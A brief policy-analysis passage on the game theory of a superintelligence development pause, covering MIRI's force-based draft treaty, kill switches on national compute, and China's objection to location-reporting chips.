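A government that is terrified of superintelligence has the most to gain from a pause, but its rivals have little reason to believe it would restart development if they cheated. This helps explain why MIRI, which expects a race to kill everyone, relies on force in its draft treaty. Plan A's kill switches would let a government punish a cheating rival without racing it or bombing its territory. But each government would first have to give its rival control over nearly all of its own compute, and China has already objected to chips that merely report their location.
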